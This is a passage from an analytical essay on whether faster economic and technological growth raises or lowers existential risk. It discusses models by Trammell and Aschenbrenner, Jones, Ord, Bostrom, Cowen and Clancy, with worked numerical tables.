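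If population growth ends, continued research may not produce enough growth for survival to be possible. In the 2020 model, long-run growth depends on a rising number of scientists. If their number stays constant, the model's research equation makes the stock of discoveries grow like t^(1/(1−φ)), where φ measures how much past discoveries help people make new ones. With φ = 0.5, discoveries grow like t². If potential consumption rises in proportion to discoveries, φ would have to be above 0.8 for survival to be possible.

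Growth faster than the minimum makes the chance of survival positive, but that chance could be very small if the hazard rate stays high for a long time before it falls.

### When the danger comes from developing technology

The planner's response also changes the effect of acceleration on transition risk. With safety spending included, the hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

If technology grows at a constant percentage rate, its pace, Ȧ, is proportional to its level, A. The hazard rate then behaves as it does in the model without transition risk, but with α + ζ in place of α, so it again follows a Kuznets curve. Survival now requires β to be larger than α + ζ.

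Suppose the pace rises briefly after safety spending has begun. If the planner did nothing, the hazard rate would be multiplied by the increase in pace to the power ζ. But a higher hazard rate makes each dollar of safety spending more valuable, so the planner cuts consumption until the two sides of the earlier condition balance again. This reduces the exponent on the pace from ζ to ζ(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1). Faster progress also shortens the exposure. Cumulative risk therefore falls if the new exponent is below 1, or

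ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values of β and γ, the limit is 5. Without a planner's response, it is 1. The table shows what happens when the pace doubles. In each row α is 1 − ζ, so that all three cases start from the path of the main simulation:

| Concurrency exponent ζ | Cumulative risk from the range, no response | Cumulative risk from the range, planner responds | Cut in consumption during the acceleration |
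|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | none |
| 1 | × 1 | × 0.57 | 24% |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.66 | 43% |

At ζ = 2, doubling the pace would double cumulative risk if nobody responded, but the planner reduces risk by about a third by cutting consumption 43% while the acceleration lasts. A government that made a smaller cut would get less of the benefit.

Acceleration is safer when γ is low. When γ is high, each further cut in consumption hurts people more, so the planner responds to a faster pace with only a small cut. With β = 2, the limit on ζ is 3 at γ = 2 and about 1.7 at γ = 4.

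For γ up to 2, the limit on ζ hardly restricts anything. If α is at least −1, the requirement that β be larger than α + ζ already keeps ζ below β + 1, and the limit is never lower than β + 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as a sign that acceleration lowers transition risk for ordinary values of γ. But it also shows how much the result depends on the assumption that society can always buy enough safety to offset the danger.

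The condition also applies only to a brief acceleration, because a longer one changes how much the planner values the future. It brings danger at once and wealth only later, so the planner may value the future less and protect it less. The condition also applies only after safety spending has begun. Before the threshold date the planner doesn't respond, so an acceleration lowers transition risk only if ζ is below 1. In the simulation, the next 25 years come before that date.

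The generous limit on ζ also depends on the assumption that safety measures cover many experiments at once. In the formula, reducing consumption to a given share of its potential lowers the hazard rate by the same proportion whether one experiment is under way or ten. This assumption fits wastewater monitoring, but not equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

Suppose a society can consume 100 units a year and plans two experiments, each of which needs 20 units of protection. If the same monitoring protects both, running them in the same year means giving up 20 units once instead of twice, which halves the loss of well-being. If each experiment needs its own equipment, running them together means giving up 40 units in one year. With a curvature of 1.5, the loss of well-being is then about 23% larger than if society gave up 20 units in each of two years, because each additional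 unit given up in a year reduces well-being by more than the last. A planner facing that larger loss would protect each experiment a little less. Acceleration would then raise transition risk slightly even at ζ = 1, where it would have no effect if the planner did not adjust protection.

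## Safety that lags behind technology

If growth speeds everything up equally, protections arrive sooner along with dangers. But some protections may not speed up. Diplomats need years to build trust with a rival power, and inspectors learn to recognize a badly run laboratory by visiting many of them. If dangers arrive sooner and these protections do not, faster growth can raise cumulative risk even when all of it is state risk.

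### Protection that improves with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. The hazard rate is the product of the technology level, A, and an index, x, which falls as policies and safety tools improve. The index depends only on the date. With a factor of 0.1 added to keep the numbers readable, the example is

δ = 0.1 × A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k.

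The exponent k determines how fast technology grows. The hazard rate is 0.1 × (1 + t)^(k−2), and the area under it is 0.1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

| k | Technology level at t = 99 | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 63 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | 100 or more | infinite | 0% |

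Stagnation, shown in the first row, is the safest choice here. Protection keeps improving during a halt, unlike in the level-only model, so the hazard rate still falls towards zero.

A temporary acceleration also raises cumulative risk. If it leaves technology permanently 10% above its original path, the hazard rate is 10% higher at every later date. At k = 0.75, such an acceleration at the start raises cumulative risk from 0.4 to 0.44 and lowers the chance of survival from 67% to 64%.

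The example is extreme because it assumes that technology only adds danger and that protection does not depend on technology. If technology also supplies some protection, so that the hazard rate rises with the square root of A, survival at k = 1 is 82% instead of zero, and catastrophe becomes certain only at k = 2. If technology makes the world safer on balance at any given date, faster growth lowers cumulative risk again.

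### How much learning makes waiting worthwhile

Most real protection probably depends partly on technology and partly on the date. Suppose that the hazard rate at every technology level falls by a small fraction s each year because people gain experience and institutions improve. Waiting a year at today's level adds one year of today's hazard. It also lowers all the hazard still to come by the fraction s. Waiting therefore lowers cumulative risk if

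s × (cumulative risk still ahead) > today's hazard rate.

In the main simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the remaining cumulative risk is 0.43. With those values, waiting lowers cumulative risk if s, the rate at which any given technology becomes less dangerous, is above roughly 0.25% a year. At that rate, the danger of a given technology would halve every 280 years.

If experience halved the danger every century, a ten-year pause would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 66%. Without any such learning, the same pause would lower it to 64.4%. Both effects are small, but the rate of learning above which a pause helps is too low to detect in practice.

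The rule assumes that learning continues at the same rate during a halt. This is doubtful, because people learn to handle a technology mostly by using it, and after some decades they may have little left to learn. The rule also assumes that lessons from one technology carry over to others, but people may learn very little about guarding against engineered pathogens from guarding nuclear warheads.

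Economists have started to build this kind of learning into models of AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge that accumulates month by month, at a rate that depends on how much computing power goes to safety research, and lowers the hazard from every later system. In the scenario that Gan uses to study risk ceilings, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The cumulative hazard ahead is about 1.39, so an early month of waiting removes about 0.115. The hazard rate at that point is only about 0.0024 a month, so waiting removes almost fifty times as much hazard as it adds.

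The ratio is so large because three quarters of the danger in this scenario comes in the last three months of an 18-month period. Gan fitted the figures to forecasters' judgments, so they show what those judgments imply and are not estimates. In the same model, if all the risk is state risk and later systems are no more dangerous than the present one, delay only adds risk, because safety knowledge still grows but there is no worse period ahead in which to use it.

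### Protection that arrives late

Protection may also lag behind technology. Regulators write rules for a new technique only after seeing it, and doctors develop treatments after encountering the disease. The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose that protection always matches the technology of τ years ago, and that the hazard rate depends on the gap:

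δ = c × (A(t) / A(t − τ))^α.

If technology grows at a constant rate g, the gap is always e^(gτ), and the hazard rate is c × e^(αgτ). Faster growth widens the gap, but it also shortens the time that each doubling of technology takes, which is 0.69/g years. The cumulative risk from each proportional step is therefore proportional to

e^(αgτ) / g.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the safest growth rate, g = 1/(ατ). With α = 1 and a lag of τ = 20 years, this rate is 5% a year. In the table, c is set so that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year at 2% growth, and the world is assumed to become safe after ten more doublings.

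| Growth rate | Hazard rate per year | Years per doubling | Cumulative risk per doubling | Chance of surviving ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 69 | 0.057 | 57% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 35 | 0.035 | 71% |
| 5% | 0.18% | 14 | 0.025 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 7 | 0.034 | 71% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 0.127 | 28% |

The safest growth rate is 5%, and growth of 2% and growth of 10% are about equally safe. Growing four times too slowly, at 1.25%, makes each doubling about twice as risky as it is at 5%, but growing four times too fast, at 20%, makes it about five times as risky.

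With α = 1, slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if protection lags behind technology by more than 1/g, the time in which technology grows by a factor of about 2.7. At 2% growth that is 50 years, so in this model a 20-year lag would be a reason to speed growth up. In a field whose capabilities double every year, the threshold is only about 17 months.

Whether faster growth shortens the lag matters at least as much as the lag's length. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Better technology had made the design step very fast, but trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining months, and a trial has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the virus. If faster growth shortened every lag in proportion, gτ would stay constant and faster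 growth would always be safer, but the steps that growth can't shorten limit how far the lag can fall.

### Speeding up some technologies and not others

If dangers arrive before the protections against them, the obvious remedy is to change the order. In 2002 Bostrom proposed doing this through what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or from other technologies. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and funders. The technologies they consider worth advancing include those that make another technology safer, those that defend against its misuse, and those that replace it with something less dangerous, as low-emission energy replaces coal.

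The three-stage example, with its dangerous stage from year 50 to year 100, shows when such a policy beats speeding up everything. Suppose a dangerous technology starts the middle stage, one protective technology ends it, and a second protective technology ends the last stage. Moving some of these three arrivals by ten years has the following effects:

| What moves by ten years | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
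|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.225 | 79.9% |
| Everything comes sooner | 0.220 | 80.3% |
| Only the protective technologies come sooner | 0.195 | 82.3% |
| Only the dangerous technology comes sooner | 0.250 | 77.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology comes later | 0.200 | 81.9% |

Bringing all technologies forward lowers cumulative risk by 0.005, while bringing forward only protective technology lowers it by 0.03. The difference of 0.025 is the added risk from the dangerous technology arriving sooner. If each technology changes the hazard rate by the same amount whenever it arrives, bringing forward only protective technology lowers risk more than bringing everything forward, as long as a dangerous technology has yet to arrive, because it avoids this added risk.

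Once the dangerous technology has arrived, speeding up protection alone is no better than speeding up everything. In year 50 of the example, a ten-year leap in either lowers cumulative risk by 0.03, because there is no further dangerous technology to bring forward. The case for general growth is therefore strongest for people who think the worst technologies already exist, while those who expect the worst ones later have more reason to favor protection.

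A protective technology may be hard to separate from a dangerous one. For example, the same biological models help to design both vaccines and pathogens. If bringing protection forward by ten years also brings the dangerous technology forward by five, cumulative risk still falls by 0.0175, more than three times the reduction from speeding up everything. A selective policy can therefore work even when the two technologies are partly linked, but people have to know which one is mainly protective, and they may guess wrong.

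Yudkowsky argues that dangerous AI work divides among many people more easily than safety work does. If he is right, we should expect general growth to speed up the dangerous work more. Suppose a dangerous project needs 1,000 researcher-years, divided in any way, and the matching safety project needs twenty one-year steps that must be done in order. With 40 researchers, the dangerous project takes 25 years, and safety is ready five years before it. If growth doubles the staff on both projects, the dangerous one takes twelve and a half years but the safety project still takes twenty, so the danger comes seven and a half years before the protection.

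Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that general progress moves almost everything forward together, so to a first approximation it changes when things happen but has little effect on how they turn out. That is a reasonable starting point for most of the economy, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the exceptions. Even small exceptions matter if perfectly balanced acceleration would produce a gain of less than one percentage point.

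In a related argument, Wei Dai said that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than the unsafe kind and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to correct the imbalance. A reader raised this in 2019 in a comment on Aschenbrenner's first draft. Alex HT replied that what matters is the resources people actually spend on safety, and that a poor and reckless world might waste the extra time. Staying poorer for longer could also make other catastrophes more likely. But this reply works only if richer societies do spend more on safety, and soon enough.

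Another forum post, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, suggests leaving the growth rate alone and raising the share of resources that goes to safety, which would flatten the peak of the hazard curve. According to the post, people worried about existential risk mostly do this already instead of trying to slow growth. In the 2020 model, this policy means moving scientists from consumption research to safety research. Slowing growth in that model slows both kinds of research, so it doesn't help safety get ahead.

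Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion program lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly as much as an extra year of progress for the entire world does in the level-only model. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on research and development, and doubling the pace of progress for a year would surely require more than doubling that spending. Growth pays for itself through higher income and safety spending does not, but the targeted program is a far cheaper way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

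Benjamin Todd, questioning Aschenbrenner on the same 2019 page, suspected that society is so far below the right level of safety spending that raising it would do much more good than raising growth. Aschenbrenner replied with the best argument for raising growth. Safety spending may improve safety only temporarily, unless it pays for research with lasting results. Even slightly faster growth for one year leaves people richer in every later year and therefore, in his model, willing to spend more on safety in each of those years. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know which was more effective.

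### Why real spending falls short

Actual spending on safety is a small fraction of what these economists recommend. Shulman and Thornley's program would cost $40 billion a year, 400 times the $100 million that Ord counted for 2020. Leigh cites a figure of 1% of GDP a year for AI risk alone, from Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). In 2020, 1% of world GDP was more than 8,000 times the spending Ord counted.

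Ord's count understates safety spending, but even a hundred times as much would be only a quarter of the smaller recommendation.

Politicians who think mainly about the next election are more impatient than the planner. At a discount rate of 5% a year instead of 2%, the planner would start spending on safety in about 50 years instead of 25, the hazard rate would peak at about 0.3% instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to roughly 45%.

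**Global public goods.** When one country pays to lower existential risk, the whole world benefits. Shulman and Thornley's program would save 8 million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $50,000 each. About 340,000 of those lives would be American, so the program would cost $1.2 million per American saved. That is still worthwhile for the US government, whose agencies value a life at more than $10 million. A country of five million people that funded the same program would pay $80 million for each of its own citizens saved, so it would sensibly leave the job to others.

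The same incentive raises the hazard rate in the planner's model. If five equal blocs each controlled a fifth of the hazard and counted only the harm to their own people, the hazard rate at any advanced level of technology would be about 3.6 times what a single planner would choose. It would still fall at the same long-run rate of 0.4% a year, so survival would remain possible, but it would be much less likely.

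**Rivalry.** Shulman considers these failures secondary. His main objection to Aschenbrenner's model is that it treats the level of risk as one collective choice between consumption and safety, "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that chose collectively would not fight nuclear wars or keep nuclear arsenals. After the SARS outbreak, it would have bought the surveillance, protective equipment and research needed to stop Covid-19. Firms and governments developing AI would feel no pressure to take risks that fall on everyone.

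The planner gives up only consumption to get safety, but a government that gives up a dangerous weapon risks being conquered by a rival that keeps one. As its people grow richer, they have more to lose from both catastrophe and defeat, so greater wealth does not favor either choice. Shulman concludes that spending on such weapons can continue however high consumption rises.

Trammell agreed that real policy falls well short, but ranked the causes differently. He reasoned that if the United States cared about the rest of the world as much as about itself, it would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much for safety. If it cared about future generations as much as the present one, the increase would be many times larger. He also worried somewhat more about careless firms and lax regulators than about arms races.

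Shulman replied that concern for the far future also raises the stakes of a rivalry. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted a preventive war because they feared a permanent totalitarian order. Shulman thought that if the great powers could cooperate, the danger to people alive today would justify plenty of safety spending, and the cost per American life saved supports him on that point.

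Gan separates the two causes in a model of three AI laboratories racing each other. Each laboratory bears only part of the risk that its speed adds (the public-goods problem) and gains by finishing before the others (rivalry). Rivalry accounts for 65% of the extra chance of catastrophe from racing if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. These shares depend on an assumption about how fast the laboratories develop AI. Gan sets the strength of rivalry so that they choose the assumed speed, so rivalry accounts for any haste that the other forces in the model can't explain.

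The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. The world's stock of warheads rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, even as the countries building them grew richer, and has since fallen to about 12,000. The fall came with arms-control treaties and the end of the Cold War, which suggests that rivalry can ease, but that when it eases depends much more on politics than on income.

The response could also come too late. Growiec and Prettner note that if a transformative AI's values become fixed before people realize that growth is adding to the danger, nobody may take the measures that the planner would have taken.

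### What the hazard equation leaves out

A government that wanted to follow the planner would still need to know what safety spending can achieve. In the 2020 model, that depends on two constants, ε for the danger from consumption and η for the protection from safety goods. If ε is much larger than η, a catastrophe can become inevitable. Critics who worked through the model doubt that either number stays fixed.

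If today's safety technology is weak but later inventions, perhaps advanced AI, turn out to be very good at preventing catastrophes, someone who measured both constants perfectly today would wrongly conclude that humanity is doomed. The opposite error is just as possible, because a safety measure that works against today's threats may fail against later ones.

People can also change what they consume. In the 2020 model's worst case, society must choose between extinction and moving so many people into safety work that life is no longer worth living. A real society could ban the most dangerous products and live comfortably on the rest, which amounts to lowering ε. The critics concluded that the path of the hazard rate depends on details such as which technologies come first and how stable the main institutions are. They thought the paper should change people's minds only a little.

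The 2024 model avoids part of this criticism, because its results don't depend on the exact values of two constants. But it still has a single index of technology and a single choice of safety spending, so it can't represent pathogens advancing faster than vaccines.

### How severe and how lasting the failure must be

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, but argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching safety sooner.

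This reply is strong for some failures. If governments spend too little on safety at every level of wealth, because they are short-sighted or because each leaves the cost to others, the hazard rate is higher than it should be but still depends only on the technology level. The level-only argument therefore applies, and an acceleration avoids more risk than it would under good policy. If governments never raise their safety spending, the hazard rate in the main simulation grows forever, and slowing down delays the catastrophe without preventing it.

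Slower growth can improve the chance of long-run survival when policy is late. If governments in the main simulation do what the planner would do, but always τ years behind, the delay multiplies the hazard rate at advanced technology levels by about e^(1.2gτ), where g is the growth rate. The safest growth rate is then roughly 1/(1.2τ). With a 20-year delay, that is about 4%. Growth of 2% would be too fast only if governments were more than about 42 years behind.

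Real delays fall on both sides of that line, or close to it. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them 13 years later. The climate scientist James Hansen told the United States Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions were still rising more than 35 years later. Neither ozone loss nor global warming is a clear existential threat, and governments might respond faster to a more frightening danger.

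A safety failure that lasts forever gives no reason to slow down for the sake of long-run survival. Slowing down helps if the failure will end on a date that does not depend on technology. Suppose that in the three-stage example the great powers will reach a lasting settlement in year 100, which will cut the hazard rate of the dangerous stage from 0.3% to 0.05% a year. A 50-year pause starting today would put the whole dangerous stage after the settlement and raise the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. Doubling the pace through the first two stages would raise it to 87%, even without a settlement. If the settlement came 50 years late, the world that had paused would have a 78% chance of survival, compared with 80% if it had not paused.

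## Arguments for maximizing growth

Some people think societies should grow as fast as they can. One reason they give is that the benefits of growth compound, so a slightly higher growth rate eventually makes people far richer. Another, independent reason is that growth makes humanity safer.

Growth can be worth having even if it is dangerous. In one case Jones works out for AI, a planner should accept a one in three chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Growth can also make humanity safer without raising living standards much, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, where most later growth goes to safety.

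Even if growth makes humanity safer, societies shouldn't necessarily maximize it. If protection lags behind technology, the safest growth rate is below the maximum, and a targeted safety program may lower risk more cheaply than general growth.

### Compounding and a long future

The best-known argument from compounding comes from the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that interviewed Cowen for its podcast, he argues that our top moral priority should be humanity's long-term future, that the way to improve it is to maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth, and that we should respect human rights while doing so.

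Cowen's first premise is that wealth makes people better off. He uses a broad measure of wealth, which he calls Wealth Plus. It includes leisure, a clean environment and human rights, according to Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*.

The second premise is that growth compounds. Over a century, income rises 2.7-fold at 1% growth, 7-fold at 2% and 19-fold at 3%. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He compares a growing economy to the "Crusonia plant", a crop imagined by the economist Frank Knight that keeps growing by itself. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that the harvest eventually becomes so valuable that small differences between plants stop mattering.

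Third, Cowen gives future well-being the same weight as present well-being. Without this premise, compounding matters much less, because discounting shrinks distant benefits almost to nothing.

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and there is no obvious way to decide whose interests should come first. Cowen argues that if one policy leads to much faster growth, its eventual benefits are large enough to decide the matter. The Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments* objects that this assumes everyone agrees on what Wealth Plus means. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under realistic conditions, no method of combining individual preferences yields a consistent ranking for society. The objection is strongest for close choices, such as between a little more income and slightly cleaner air. It matters less when one path leaves people seven times as rich as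 the other, because that path would rank higher under almost any reasonable definition.

Cowen argues that the pursuit of growth must be sustainable and must not violate "inviolable human rights". *Book notes stubborn attachments* (2018) lists making civilization more stable and dealing with environmental problems alongside growth. Growth that made a collapse much more likely would therefore not meet Cowen's standard.

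This protects the argument from an obvious objection, but it leaves open how much growth to give up for a given gain in safety. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cowen for 80,000 Hours, doubted that faster growth would effectively protect humanity's future. Noahpinion's *Book review stubborn attachments* (2019) points out that lowering the risk of pandemics and nuclear war would also serve Cowen's goal. The reviewer thought Cowen's premises supported more basic research and green technology rather than laissez-faire economics.

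Cowen's answer depends on how long he expects humanity to last. According to the Foresight Institute's notes on a discussion of his book *Stubborn Attachments*, existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, but Cowen has more modest ones in mind. He once said he expected people to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years.

Suppose, for example, that a year of life today is worth 2 units of well-being, and that growth raises this by 0.02 units a year for 500 years, after which it stays at 12. (Growth can't continue forever, since 2% a year for 50,000 years would multiply income by a number with more than 400 digits.) If humanity's end date is fixed, reaching every stage of growth a year sooner replaces one year at 2 units with one year at 12, a gain of 10 units. If humanity lasts 1,000 years, its whole future is worth 9,500 units, so a one in 950 chance of immediate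 extinction would cancel the gain. If it lasts 50,000 years, a one in 60,000 chance would cancel it.

Cowen rejects discounting, but expecting a short future has much the same effect. Someone who accepts all his moral premises but thinks humanity could last a million years should put safety well ahead of growth.

### Bostrom on safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than 10 trillion human lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

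Bostrom then argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put lowering existential risk ahead of maximizing speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, while a 1% chance of extinction would lose a hundredth of it in expectation. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

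Putting safety before speed in this way doesn't imply that slower progress is safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, a ten-year leap forward today raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. At Bostrom's rate, that is worth about 7 million years of delay, far more than the ten years saved. A utilitarian who believed the simulation would therefore want the leap almost entirely because it makes survival more likely, and should oppose it just as strongly if it lowered the chance of survival by the same amount.

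The exchange rate between risk and delay also depends on humanity having a very long future if it avoids catastrophe now. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last only 1,000 more years, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify about ten years' delay.

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. He considers that loss roughly as serious as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but not overriding.

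Speed matters more to a person-affecting utilitarian if medical advances could keep some people alive long enough to benefit from later technology. Such a utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Many people probably care about future generations and also want to live longer themselves, so neither of Bostrom's cases fits them exactly.

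### Whether progress brings the end closer

The philosopher Toby Ord questions the compounding argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought. He draws a curve of humanity's quality of life over time, which generally rises. If all progress jumped ahead by a year, the curve would shift a year to the left, so quality of life would be higher at almost every date.

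The value of advancing progress by a year depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year earlier. If the date is fixed, for instance by the sun burning out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final one. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through the discovery of a weapon that soon destroys humanity, the end comes a year earlier, and people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that listeners reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

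Write q₀ for the quality of life today and q_T for the quality at the end. If the end moves forward by a fraction f of a year, advancing progress by a year changes the total value of the future by

(1 − f) × q_T − q₀.

In the earlier example, with 2 units today and 12 at the end, the change is +10 if the end date stays fixed, +4 if it moves six months closer, and −2 if it moves a year closer.

Advancing progress can therefore be a good bet even if the end date probably moves. Someone unsure whether it stays fixed or moves a full year should favor the advance if the chance that it stays fixed exceeds q₀/q_T, which is one in six here. The loss is at most one year at today's quality, while the gain grows with the quality of the final years. If billions of planets might eventually be inhabited, even a tiny chance of a fixed end date would justify advancing progress, though this conclusion deserves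 the same suspicion as other arguments from tiny chances of vast futures.

Ord argues that advocates of progress rely on historical evidence about living standards, which can't show whether progress will shorten humanity's future. He doesn't claim that progress is bad. He adds that economists usually miss the problem because they assume that growth continues forever. In his view, discounting the future doesn't solve it, because the argument for progress would then depend on caring less about the people who would bear the harm.

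Ord also considers speeding up only the beneficial parts of progress. If advancing everything is bad but advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that this selective approach would favor moral and institutional progress and might even favor delaying technology and economic growth.

Irrationality Community's *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that worlds destroyed by their own technology probably end early, never spread far beyond Earth and have worse institutions. Most of the value therefore lies in worlds that end at a fixed time, where faster progress helps, so people should act as if they live in one of those. The post acknowledges that this argument could fail if self-destruction is much more likely, for example if it is 15 times as likely as a fixed end but worlds with a fixed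 end are only 10 times as valuable.

That comparison uses the total value of each kind of world, but advancing progress loses only one year at today's quality. At odds of 15 to 1, the advance is still worthwhile in Ord's model if the final years are more than 16 times as good as today. The writer's more serious worry is that moving faster may encourage carelessness and so make self-destruction more likely.

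Ord's two cases leave out the possibility that faster progress prevents a catastrophe, because each holds the cause of humanity's end fixed. His second case, in which a particular discovery is fatal whenever it comes, is an extreme form of transition risk. Under state risk, by contrast, moving faster can prevent the catastrophe. At the hazard rate assumed for today, advancing progress by a year removes a risk of about 0.1%, which is worth about 9.5 units if survivors would go on to have a future worth 9,500 units, as in the example. Ord doubted that progress could lengthen humanity's future by removing natural risks, because those are already small. But he said he would be delighted if someone could show that it does lengthen the future, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about man-made risk is an attempt to do so.

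### How much danger fast growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks what a society should do if fast growth is dangerous. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption for ever. The figures here come from the November 2023 working paper.

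Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Society should therefore keep using the AI until v reaches 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

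How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility:

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

(Jones gives the results for 1, 2 and 3. The row for 1.5, the curvature in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, applies his formula.)

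When the curvature of utility is 1, the value of life rises very slowly with income, so people must become 55 times as rich before more growth stops being worth the risk. When it is 2, they need to become only 57% richer. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when v, the value of life relative to consumption, reaches 5. Because v is already 6, people should never use the AI, whatever the curvature. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the table is useful for seeing how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, but not for deciding how long to run a real AI.

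His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI, and compares adoption with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that a planner should accept:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
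| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth barely changes the answer at a curvature of 2 or 3, because well-being has a ceiling. The answer changes a great deal if AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people grow richer, and it directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

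Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk if lives stay the same length, but more if they get longer. When he lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost fully, the risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, at a curvature of 2. With longer lives it rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too.

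I doubt the last figure is a good guide to policy. Jones imagines a world where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so someone who cares about total well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and total well-being would not rise. Longer lives would still greatly benefit people alive today, which fits Bostrom's person-affecting case better than his utilitarian one.

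Jones's model also doesn't let the planner wait for a safer version of the same technology. A planner who could wait might reject a risk that Jones's planner accepts. Jones acknowledges this, and *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that builds on his model, finds that a pause is best in some cases. Finally, these models assume that a society that refuses AI faces no other risk of extinction, so they can show how much risk is worth accepting for growth, but not whether growth makes people safer.

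### The returns to dangerous science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024, first published in 2023) quantifies a similar choice by considering a one-year pause in all science. People would later be slightly poorer and die slightly younger than otherwise, but a dangerous period in which terrorists could engineer deadly viruses would also begin a year later.

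Clancy estimates that a year of science permanently raises incomes by about 0.25% and lengthens lives by about 0.19 years. If science brings no new dangers, a dollar spent on it does about 70 times as much good in his preferred model as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science stops being worthwhile when the dangerous period adds more than about 0.13 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death. Covid-19 added about 0.1 percentage points in 2021, so the threshold is equivalent to a disaster somewhat worse than Covid every year.

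For the actual danger, he used forecasts from a tournament in which people with good records in short-term forecasting ("superforecasters") debated existential risks with specialists. The two groups differed widely:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.002% | 0.039% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which faster science is not worth the risk | 19,000 years | 95 years |

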